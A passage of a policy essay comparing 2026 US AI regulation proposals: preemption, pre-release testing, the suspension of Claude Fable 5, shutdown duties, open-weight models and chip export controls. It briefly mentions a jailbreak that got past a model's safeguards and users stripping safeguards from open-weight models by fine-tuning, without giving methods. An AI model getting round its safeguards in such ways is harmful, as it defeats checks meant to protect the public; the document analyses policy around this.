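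In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz thinks this kind of trade could be acceptable if the details were good. He worries that Congress would water down state laws that are already compromises, that the federal government might choose not to enforce the resulting law, and that fines of a million dollars are far too small. He would let Congress preempt state rules on the specific matters it regulates, such as audits and frameworks. But he thinks giving up every state law on frontier risk would be a great deal to concede for modest transparency, because Congress might never return to the subject.

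Anthropic's June proposal comes close to his position. Anthropic argues that Congress should preempt state law only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. Even then, preemption should cover only specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risks and closely related reporting. Courts should resolve doubts in favour of the states, and obeying the federal law should not protect a developer from liability under state law. OpenAI also opposes blanket immunity, but its blueprint has no comparable rule for resolving doubts about which state laws survive.

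Anthropic would still get some relief, because its test compares a federal law with Anthropic's own framework, which is more lenient in places than the strictest state law. The framework gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A federal law with the 15-day deadline could satisfy Anthropic's condition and displace the shorter ones. It could also replace the Illinois compliance audit with the self-certification and outside review of risks that Anthropic proposes. Anthropic would keep more of its state obligations under this clause than OpenAI would under its own plan, and far more than under the leaked draft.

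## Licences and testing before release

A developer can write a safety framework or hire an auditor while its models stay on sale, but a rule that requires testing before release can keep a finished model off the market. That delay may cost a large developer far more than the tests. The cost depends on who decides whether the model can be released and how long the decision takes.

### Who decides and who waits

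A development licence requires a company to get permission before it trains a model. The regulator judges the company's plans and record, because the model doesn't exist yet, and a company that is refused has no model to sell. Under approval before release, the company trains the model at its own risk, and the regulator then decides whether the public may use it. Testing without a veto leaves that decision to the company. An outside body examines the model and reports its findings, and the company waits to release it until the tests end or a deadline passes.

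A law can require both a licence and testing before release. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, a regulator would authorise the training of any model above a high compute threshold, agree with the developer on what the finished model must demonstrate, and check the results before release. The developer might therefore have to wait for the regulator both before training and before release. The scheme borrows heavily from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs.

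### The proposals since 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known request for licences in May 2023, when he told a Senate hearing that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities". Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a newsletter article critical of such plans, quotes his testimony. Under his proposal, a new federal agency would issue the licences. According to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported the agency, while Google's Kent Walker thought licensing worth exploring but preferred regulators who already knew each sector.

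The timing suited OpenAI. It had released GPT-4 that March, and a licensing law would have applied mainly to models not yet trained, including those its competitors needed to catch up. The law would also have applied to OpenAI's own next model, so the timing is a reason for suspicion but far from proof.

Congress never passed such a law, and neither did the states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The 2026 House discussion draft offers only a voluntary testing programme, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

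OpenAI no longer asks for a regulator with a veto. In its June 2026 blueprint, it proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models, test the most capable ones before public release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend fixes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

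Drug regulation once had a similar deadline. A 1938 law first required American companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and it gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to reject the drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. Unlike the FDA, CAISI could not reject a product even within its deadline, and if Congress underfunded it, models would reach the public untested. OpenAI does ask Congress to fund CAISI properly, so this weakness in the design is not necessarily deliberate.

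Amodei has moved the other way and now wants AI regulation to resemble the FAA's control of aircraft. In his June essay, he proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release. He would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

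Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published the same month, proposes a milder plan with an industry-funded regulator under federal supervision. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a developer would attest to the regulator that it had followed its own safety framework and applied appropriate standards for testing. Independent auditors would check the developer's procedures once a year and might also examine its models once technical standards exist. An attestation takes no longer than the developer's own checks, so this plan would delay Google very little.

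Google's Demis Hassabis went further in a personal essay in July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He suggested that developers start by voluntarily sharing frontier models with a new standards body up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. He said in an interview that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). According to Lawfare, Bloomberg reported within days that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

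| Plan | Must the developer submit to a test? | Can a bad result stop the release? | Limit on the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | None given in the essay |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Yes, once CAISI is ready | No | A deadline in law, after which the developer may release |
| Google, June 2026 | Not at first; it attests to its own checks | Not specified | None needed for an attestation |
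| Hassabis, July 2026 | Not at first | Not at first; later yes, in the US market | Up to 30 days while voluntary |

These plans would restrict the companies that proposed them to different degrees. Amodei would let a regulator take away Anthropic's most valuable product. OpenAI accepts a delay but would still decide for itself whether to release a model, and Google's corporate plan would hardly interrupt its releases. If the developers are trying to keep everyone else out together, they have not agreed on how strictly the rules should bind their own companies.

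### The price of thirty days

A model that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $0.8 billion every 30 days:

$10 billion × 30 / 365 ≈ $0.82 billion.

Customers can usually keep paying for the previous model while they wait, so the developer doesn't usually forgo the whole amount. If the new model raises yearly sales from $8 billion to $10 billion, a 30-day wait costs about $160 million in sales. The developer also saves the cost of running the new model during that month. But some customers may switch to a competitor permanently, and losing 1% of $10 billion in sales would cost another $100 million every year.

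Developers already spend some of that time testing. OpenAI says it spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 before it announced the model in June 2026. If a government tester worked alongside OpenAI's staff during those weeks, a 30-day rule might delay the release by only a few days.

Unlike the price of an audit, lost sales grow with the size of the seller. A follower whose only model earns $200 million a year would lose $16 million in sales over 30 days, or about 8% of its yearly revenue. The leader, with $10 billion a year, would lose the same share. Like Carpenter's drug companies, the two differ in how much cash they have. A follower with $300 million in the bank that spends $60 million a month more than it earns has five months to release its next model, and a month's wait uses up a fifth of that time. Anthropic, with $81 billion from its share sale, would not be in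 danger of running out of money, and neither would Google, although it may be the follower in a given month.

A refusal would hurt the follower even more. It has already paid to train the model and may have nothing else to sell, while the leader can keep selling its older models.

A developer also gains most from a mandatory wait before release if it is ahead when the rule takes effect. Suppose the leader's model is already on sale and a follower finishes a better one on 1 March. Without the law, the follower takes the lead that day; with a 30-day wait, it does so on 31 March. The original leader finishes its reply on 1 June but, under the law, cannot release it until 1 July. The follower leads for 92 days in either case, but the law gives the original leader an extra month in first place that it does not lose later. This advantage occurs only once, and it is worth little if the leader is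 about to release a better model itself.

Updates are harder to fit into a testing schedule. Developers revise some models every few weeks. If a test takes 30 days and the tester can examine several versions at once, the public always uses a version at least a month old. If the tester can examine only one at a time, a developer that finishes a version every 20 days would produce 18 in a year, of which the tester could clear 12. The other six, which might include repairs to security flaws, would still be waiting.

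Developers would probably respond by saving up their changes for fewer, larger releases. OpenAI wants to avoid this with clear thresholds for when a later version needs a new test, and Google would require an attestation only for a materially new model. Both proposals would give developers a reason to want a narrow definition of a new model. A company could divide a large improvement into steps that each stay below the threshold, so the tester would have to measure the change since the last version it examined, rather than since the last release.

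Daniel Castro of the think tank ITIF expects any review of this kind to be slow. Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* quotes his warning that innovation could "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". Events in 2026 partly supported his view, though most of the delay came from orders and requests that no testing law governed.

### What the government held back in 2026

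Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".

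This period ends when selected partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer spent 30 days with the government and another 30 with partners, the public would wait 60 days. But the arrangement is voluntary, and the order states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Trump had been due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May. He rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft allowed for 90 days of government access instead of 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. For the model earning $10 billion a year, the extra 60 days are worth up to $1.6 billion in sales. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, calls the signed version voluntary in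 form in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), but points out that it creates a review window managed by the government.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale, and the more tightly restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Customers were without Fable 5 for 19 days. The department lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Selected organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

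The department did this through export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, rather than through the new testing programme. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of those powers for such a purpose.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique turned up a few minor software flaws, and it said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. This account comes from the company under suspicion, and the government's evidence is not public. The statement also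 mentions that the government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so going through a voluntary test did not protect Anthropic from a recall.

Nobody has published what the suspension cost. If Fable 5 had been earning $10 billion a year, the 19 days would have cost Anthropic at most $0.52 billion, and less in practice because customers could still use its other models. Anthropic's competitors kept selling theirs. A delay for one company hurts it more than an equal delay for every company would, because its customers can switch to a competitor.

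On 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, gave access only to a small group of trusted partners. It planned a general release "in the coming weeks". Park, in *The Federal Gate*, puts the number of partners at about 20 and quotes a staff memo in which Altman said the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Park attributes this to the executive order. However, the order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, so the government made its request before the official process was due. OpenAI could in theory have declined, but doing so two weeks after the action against Anthropic would have been a considerable risk.

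In August, ARI claimed that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Such a pattern would help justify the binding federal rules ARI campaigns for, and the summary in which it made the claim named no cases. The two episodes in June support part of the claim. The government did restrict leading models, and Anthropic says it wasn't told exactly why. But Fable 5 was already on sale, and OpenAI did release GPT-5.6 to some customers. Two episodes in one month are also weak evidence that the government was doing this regularly.

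OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for compulsory testing, but neither got what it proposed. OpenAI's blueprint would have let it release GPT-5.6 to everyone once a deadline passed, whatever the government thought. Amodei's plan would have allowed Fable 5 to be suspended, but only for one of the four dangers and after a third party had assessed it. Anthropic repeated in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

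Anthropic deserves credit for still supporting a veto on the day it lost its best models. But the suspension also changed how much of a burden a veto would be. A law that lets a regulator block releases is a serious burden if the government would otherwise leave models alone, but it might be a relief if the government can already recall a model at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon without giving detailed reasons.

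To guard against arbitrary orders, ARI proposes that senior officials could halt a dangerous model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force while the court considered the evidence, but only for a fixed period. At $10 billion a year, a three-day halt would cost a developer about $82 million. The rule would mostly protect companies at the frontier, because theirs are the models officials want to stop.

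### Whether experience shortens the wait

Critics of approval argue that it favours established firms even when the regulator is honest. Tech Trenches extends Erickson's point about fixed costs to a 30-day review, which it calls a wall for smaller developers. It cites a 2010 study for the Small Business Administration that put the yearly cost of federal regulation at $10,585 per employee in firms with fewer than 20 people and $7,755 in firms with more than 500. Tech Trenches admits that economists contest these figures. The study's estimates also cover all federal regulation, and a 36% gap per employee is a modest barrier.

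Familiarity with the regulator could matter more than paperwork. Like the drug regulator in Carpenter's model, CAISI might decide sooner about developers it already knows. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor test their models before release. SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026) reports that those three companies agreed to such testing in May 2026. Testers who have examined several generations of Claude know how its safeguards work and whom to call about a strange result. They would have to learn all this about a newcomer's model while the newcomer waited.

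Aviation certification gives experienced companies a similar advantage. In the FAA process that *Certified Safe* adapts, the applicant and the regulator together draw up the requirements and the testing plan, so a company that has done it before knows what evidence the regulator will accept. The dominance of Boeing and Airbus, which build nearly all large passenger jets, is weak evidence that certification keeps rivals out, because designing such an aircraft costs billions of dollars before any regulator examines it. That expense would keep most newcomers out anyway.

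A regulator can also trust a familiar company too much. *Certified Safe* credits the FAA with remarkable success, citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count leaves out two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people after the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. So quicker reviews for experienced developers may harm safety as well as competition.

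The main reply to the critics is that AI reviews would be short. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, including trials. A company whose experience cuts that time by a tenth gains about nine months. If AI reviews were limited to 30 days, experience could save a company 30 days at most. Even that would be useful in a field where the leading laboratories are only a few months apart, and the limit might not last. The FDA's original 60-day limit tripled in 1962, and Hassabis says his own framework could be "ratcheted up" if the dangers grow.

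OpenAI's proposed deadline would protect newcomers. If CAISI reviewed familiar companies' models first, a new company could still release its model once the deadline passed. Amodei's essay offers no such protection, so an untested model might stay off the market indefinitely. A legislature could keep the veto he proposes and still help newcomers by publishing the tests in advance and giving the regulator enough staff to start each review the day a model arrives.

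Most small startups would not have to go through testing before release. Hassabis would exempt any model that falls short of the frontier on a set of benchmarks, and Anthropic's June framework sets revenue and spending thresholds. The company with the most to fear from an unfamiliar regulator is a well-funded newcomer with one excellent model, no history with the testers and a few months of cash.

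## Rules that open-weight models cannot meet

Anthropic could disable Claude Fable 5 for every customer in June 2026 because its customers had access to the model but no copy of it. Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3, an open-weight model it released the following month. The company could close its service and delete the download page, but everyone who had already downloaded the weights would still have a working model.

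Several other safety measures depend on keeping control of the weights. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, suspend a user's account and fix a weak safeguard for everyone at once. An open-weight developer can do this only for customers who use its own servers. Other users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and they don't have to install a safer version. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published by Microsoft in support of open weights, concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

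A law could apply the same words to every developer and still rule out open-weight releases. Suppose it requires each developer to be able to shut down its model, and the system for doing so costs $2 million a year to maintain. A closed developer with $2 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on that system. If the duty extends to copies on other people's computers, an open-weight developer cannot comply however much it spends, so it would have to stop publishing weights. If the duty covers only copies the developer runs itself, the open-weight developer would pay about the same as the closed one.

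### Shutdown duties in three texts

| Text | What the developer must be able to do | Copies held by others |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Stop training and shut down its models | Exempt from the shutdown duty, but not from all the safety duties |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026 bill) | Slow, suspend or shut down its models | No express rule; the sponsor says open-weight models are unaffected |
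| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Restrict access to deployed models if an agency requires it, in extreme cases | Not mentioned |

Legislators wrote the first two of these. Only the third is a developer's own proposal.

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defines a "full shutdown" in its final text as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered model or derivative "controlled by a developer". Open-source developers had feared that they would have to switch off models they no longer controlled, but this definition exempted copies on other people's servers. The duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours was also limited to models the developer controlled.

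The bill's duties of reasonable care extended to copies outside the developer's control. A developer could not have released a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Meta would not have had to switch off other people's copies of a covered Llama model, but it would have had to consider what they might do with the model before publishing it. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model at the bill's $100 million threshold.

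A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model and taken on the duties itself. Read literally, the definition of a derivative left out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, possibly through a drafting error, since removing a model's safeguards can cost far less than that. The original developer would still have had to explain how its tests dealt with such modifications.

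SB 1047 would also have created a way to stop some copies without the developer's help. Cloud companies with very large computing clusters would have needed the ability to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models, if the customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model. This would not have stopped a copy running on a few privately owned machines. California's later law, SB 53, has no shutdown requirement.

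Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would cover a company that operates an AI system costing more than $100 million in computing power to develop, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The Department of Homeland Security could order the company to shut the system down after a serious incident and fine it up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed. Lieu argues that the June order against Anthropic showed the need for a proper procedure. In an article on the bill, he calls that order a "blunt trade instrument" that gave the government no option between doing nothing and a complete shutdown.

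A company that only publishes weights and runs no service would fall outside this definition. In an interview reproduced in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu said the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which he called "a difficult problem". However, the bill has no equivalent of SB 1047's phrase about models the developer controls. It covers a company that publishes a model's weights and also earns $500 million from hosting that model, and a court would have to decide whether shutting down "such technology" means shutting down only the company's own servers. The narrower reading seems much more likely, because the required powers concern user accounts and access.

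Under that reading, an order could cost such a company its hosting revenue while customers moved to another host running the same model. The bill would also cover the new host if it earned enough from the model, because the definition includes anyone who operates the system, not just whoever trained it. The department would also have to update the definitions every year, taking into account how companies make weights available, so a later official could include open-weight developers without returning to Congress.

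Anthropic's June framework lets an agency require a developer to restrict the use of models it has already deployed, but only "in extreme cases". The framework does not mention open weights. Under this clause, an agency could require the developer of an open-weight model to close its own service, but could not sensibly demand more.

The framework's option of blocking further releases could hurt an open-weight developer more than a closed one, because the block would last until the developer corrected the problem an evaluator had found. A closed developer can correct it by withdrawing the model or adding a safeguard, but an open-weight developer may have no way to correct a dangerous release, so the block might never end. An agency would presumably find some way around this, and the framework would let courts decide on remedies, but Anthropic did not say what should happen.

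The evaluator would also consider a developer's active safeguards. Suppose two models can give equally useful help with a biological weapon. The evaluator might accept the closed one because it has a filter that blocks nearly all such requests. It might reject the open one because it would have to assume that somebody will run it without a filter. The test is the same for both developers, but only the closed model's developer can use a filter to pass it. This affects open-weight developers even if nobody asks them to recall anything, and more so as their models improve.

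### What the developers have asked for

The argument over open weights intensified in July 2026, after Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models. American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who said on 22 July that the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access" within a national framework, and that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". The headline is stronger than anything OpenAI says in the article. OpenAI did not explain how its national framework would treat published weights.

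The next day OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" (Forlini, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the open letter, whose signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". OpenAI and Google, which had not signed at first, did so that weekend. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Meta, Mistral, Cohere and SpaceX. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026).

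Amodei gave his reasons in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, "open and closed". He wanted the tests to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, and to apply worldwide, which would require China's cooperation.

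None of these public statements contains a request for a government to forbid publishing weights or to make developers recall them. Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using open models would do little against attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He admitted that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

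The letter's signatories argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders who can inspect a model will find its flaws. But Amodei thought wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, particularly in biology, where a defence against a new virus could take years to deploy. He wanted tests before release to settle the question. He also mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make open-weight models safer, so he did not assume that a capable open model must fail those tests.

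Sacks alleged that Anthropic was using safety to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He inferred this motive partly from Anthropic's refusal to sign a letter. Amodei says he disagrees with two of the letter's claims, which could also explain the refusal.

A report about private lobbying may be better evidence. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. If that is true, OpenAI was working against at least the spirit of a letter it had signed, and Anthropic was asking for more than Amodei's post suggests. The summary does not specify which restrictions they wanted, and limits on Chinese distillation would be consistent with both companies' public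 positions. A restriction on Chinese models would also leave Meta, Nvidia and Mistral free to publish their weights.

Part of the case against Anthropic follows from Amodei's public request and does not depend on the secret lobbying. He writes that safeguards are very difficult to apply to open models and that released weights "cannot be withdrawn". He should therefore expect a compulsory test to stop some open models whose closed equivalents would pass. That result would help a company that sells only closed models, but an impartial tester might also reach it if the danger is real.

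### Who would bear the burden

A strict recall duty would affect developers very differently, depending on how much of their business relies on published weights.

| Developer | What it does with weights | Likely effect if it had to be able to recall every copy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Does not publish Claude's weights | Very small |
| OpenAI | Publishes some models, sells its strongest as closed ones | Loses a sideline |
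| Google | Publishes the Gemma models, keeps Gemini closed | Loses a sideline |
| Meta | Published the Llama models, keeps its leading Muse Spark model closed | Smaller than when Llama was its flagship |
| Mistral | Publishes many models and sells hosting and support | Loses much of what sets it apart |
| Nvidia | Publishes models and sells the chips that run them | Could lose some demand for chips |
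| Moonshot and DeepSeek | Publish leading models | Severe where a government can enforce it |

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Meta, which became known in AI for its open-weight Llama models, has since moved toward closed ones. Because several companies have developed both kinds, a rule against open weights would not simply be closed developers restricting open ones. Such a rule would still hurt OpenAI less than it would hurt Mistral, because OpenAI earns its money from closed models. OpenAI might even gain if the rule removed cheaper competitors. Anthropic has the clearest interest in such a rule because it has no comparable open-weight business to lose.

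Anthropic and OpenAI could benefit considerably from rules that open-weight models cannot meet. Customers who can run a capable model on hardware of their choice have a reason to refuse high prices. Michele Catasta of Replit, a company that builds services on other developers' models, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". He thought banning them would set an awful precedent.

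The companies defending open weights also have commercial interests. Forlini points out that more capable free models mean more customers for Nvidia's chips. Huang also has reason to want customers other than OpenAI and Anthropic, which are trying to depend less on his chips. The Decoder notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models made by others. Replit would have cheaper models to build on. Readers who discount Anthropic's warnings because it sells closed models should discount the letter by a similar amount.

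Some supporters of open-weight models have no such business. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. Researchers can examine and modify open-weight models in ways that developers of closed models rarely allow. A recall duty would therefore harm people who do not compete with any developer, and a comparison of developers' revenues would not show that harm.

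Advocates can also borrow Anthropic's objection to the June order, that other public models could do the same things. The Next Web observes that the letter's argument is much the same, since restricting one category of models leaves the capability available elsewhere. This argument is good when an open model is catching up with others on the market, but it would not apply to an open model that was the first to have a dangerous ability.

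### American and European policy

The American government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it. President Biden had requested a report on the subject in his 2023 executive order on AI, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, published it that July. The agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time. It proposed judging open weights by how much danger they add beyond that already posed by closed models and other technology. It also recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of growing risk, and be ready to act if they appeared. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan went further and encouraged companies to publish open models.

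By August 2026 open-weight developers had an advantage in federal testing. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the voluntary process created after Trump's June order would apply only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, in The Straits Times, reported that Chinese open models would be exempt too and called the decision a setback for Amodei. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that open-weight models could still face review later if their abilities jumped.

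Under this arrangement, Anthropic might hold back a new model for up to 30 days while Moonshot published one immediately. Anthropic could escape the review by publishing Claude's weights, but that would give away its main product. For now, federal testing burdens the closed developers that critics accuse of seeking protection. Amodei's proposal to test open models as well would impose a new burden on his rivals, but it would also remove an advantage the White House has given them.

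The exemption was easier to defend if open models were behind in the abilities the programme tests. Even Kimi K3 trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to The Decoder. But the guidelines exempt models because their weights are published, regardless of their ability. A programme that tested every model above a given level of hacking ability would still exempt most open models, but would cover any that caught up.

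The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators. The exemption does not apply if a model poses systemic risk, in which case its developer has the same testing and reporting duties whether the model is open or closed. Mistral and the Chinese developers are therefore more likely to have testing duties in Europe than in the United States.

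The Act also lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The same power applies to models with published weights. Mistral could obey an order to withdraw a model by removing the download page and closing its hosted service. It could ask other websites to delete their copies, but it could not make a company that had downloaded the weights delete them.

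## Export controls and bans on Chinese models

A government cannot recall an open-weight model, but it can make the developer's next one harder to train and stop its own agencies from using the current one. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked the US government to limit Chinese developers' access to American chips. OpenAI has also asked it to keep untested models out of government. The chip controls directly target rivals such as Moonshot and DeepSeek and impose almost no requirements on the American developers who propose them.

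### How the restrictions work

Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, and the leading supplier is Nvidia, an American company. Under an export control, the seller needs a licence to ship such chips to China, which the government can refuse. A Chinese developer that cannot buy the chips openly has more expensive options. This table uses invented costs to show how the measures depend on each other.

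| How the developer gets the same computing power | Yearly cost | Measure that closes the route |
|---|---|---|
| Buys American chips openly | $100 million | Export ban on chips |
| Rents American chips in another country | $120 million | Limits on remote access |
| Buys smuggled American chips | $170 million | Checks on where chips are |
| Uses Chinese chips | $250 million | Export ban on chipmaking equipment |

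The export ban alone costs this developer only $20 million a year, because it can rent chips instead. Limits on remote access add $50 million, and location checks add $80 million. If the developer earns $500 million a year, the three measures together cost it 30% of its revenue. A ban with a large loophole has little effect, so people who want chip controls to work tend to ask for several measures at once.

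An equipment ban limits how many chips Chinese factories can make, so a developer might not find enough at any price. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an analysis that Anthropic has cited, in which the total computing capacity of Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Renting chips abroad was probably a bigger loophole than smuggling them, according to *Afera Jensen Huang je le vrh ledene gore* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, and some of it was legal. Customs officers can stop a box of chips at a port, but a company in Beijing can use chips in Singapore without moving them. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill then spent 294 days in a Senate committee, according to *Nvidia, China and the Weaponisation of “National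 Security”* (alimcforever, 2026), a commentary hostile to the controls. By mid-November the Commerce Department had issued its own regulation to restrict China's remote access to advanced computing (Kurland, 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*).

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, gives a developer short of chips another way to keep up, because it saves much of the work of discovering good answers. ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) notes that distillation is fairly common in the AI industry. American developers object when competitors do it on an industrial scale and against their terms of use. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

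Those 16 million answers would have cost only about half a million dollars if each ran to 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) at $15 per million tokens, then the price of output from Anthropic's mid-range model. A developer can defend itself by checking customers' identities, closing suspicious accounts and warning its competitors about them. Governments can add penalties, and the Trump administration has threatened Chinese laboratories with sanctions. These measures force the Chinese developer to find another source of training data or to pay more people to disguise its accounts.

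A procurement ban reduces a Chinese developer's sales rather than raising its costs. Government offices can't use the model, and if the ban also covers products built on the model, companies that sell to the government have a reason to avoid it.

Chip controls mostly affect future Chinese models and do much less about those that already exist. An American company that hosts Kimi K3 on its own servers can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford, so the controls don't raise its costs. Anthropic would still face price competition from that model until better ones made it obsolete. A developer worried mainly about losing customers this year would therefore get more from a ban on Chinese models than from chip controls.

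### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Amodei was publicly arguing for tighter chip controls in January 2025, before DeepSeek alarmed American investors with a cheap model that came close to the best American ones. Many people took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed, but Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that developers who learn to train more efficiently usually spend the savings on a stronger model, so the number of chips a country has would matter more than before. He also denied that the controls were a way to avoid competing with China.

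OpenAI went further in a March 2025 submission to the White House on the administration's planned AI strategy. It called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled, and compared the risk of building on its models to that of using Huawei's equipment. It proposed that countries in the most trusted tier of the American chip-export system ban Chinese equipment, along with Chinese models that violate users' privacy and create security risks. A spokesperson then told TechCrunch that OpenAI was not advocating restrictions on people using models like DeepSeek's. She said it wanted more countries to have American chips, on condition that their data centres did not rely on risky Chinese technology. By that account, OpenAI was not asking the government to ban Americans from using the models, but the condition could still have shut Chinese suppliers out of data centres in allied countries.

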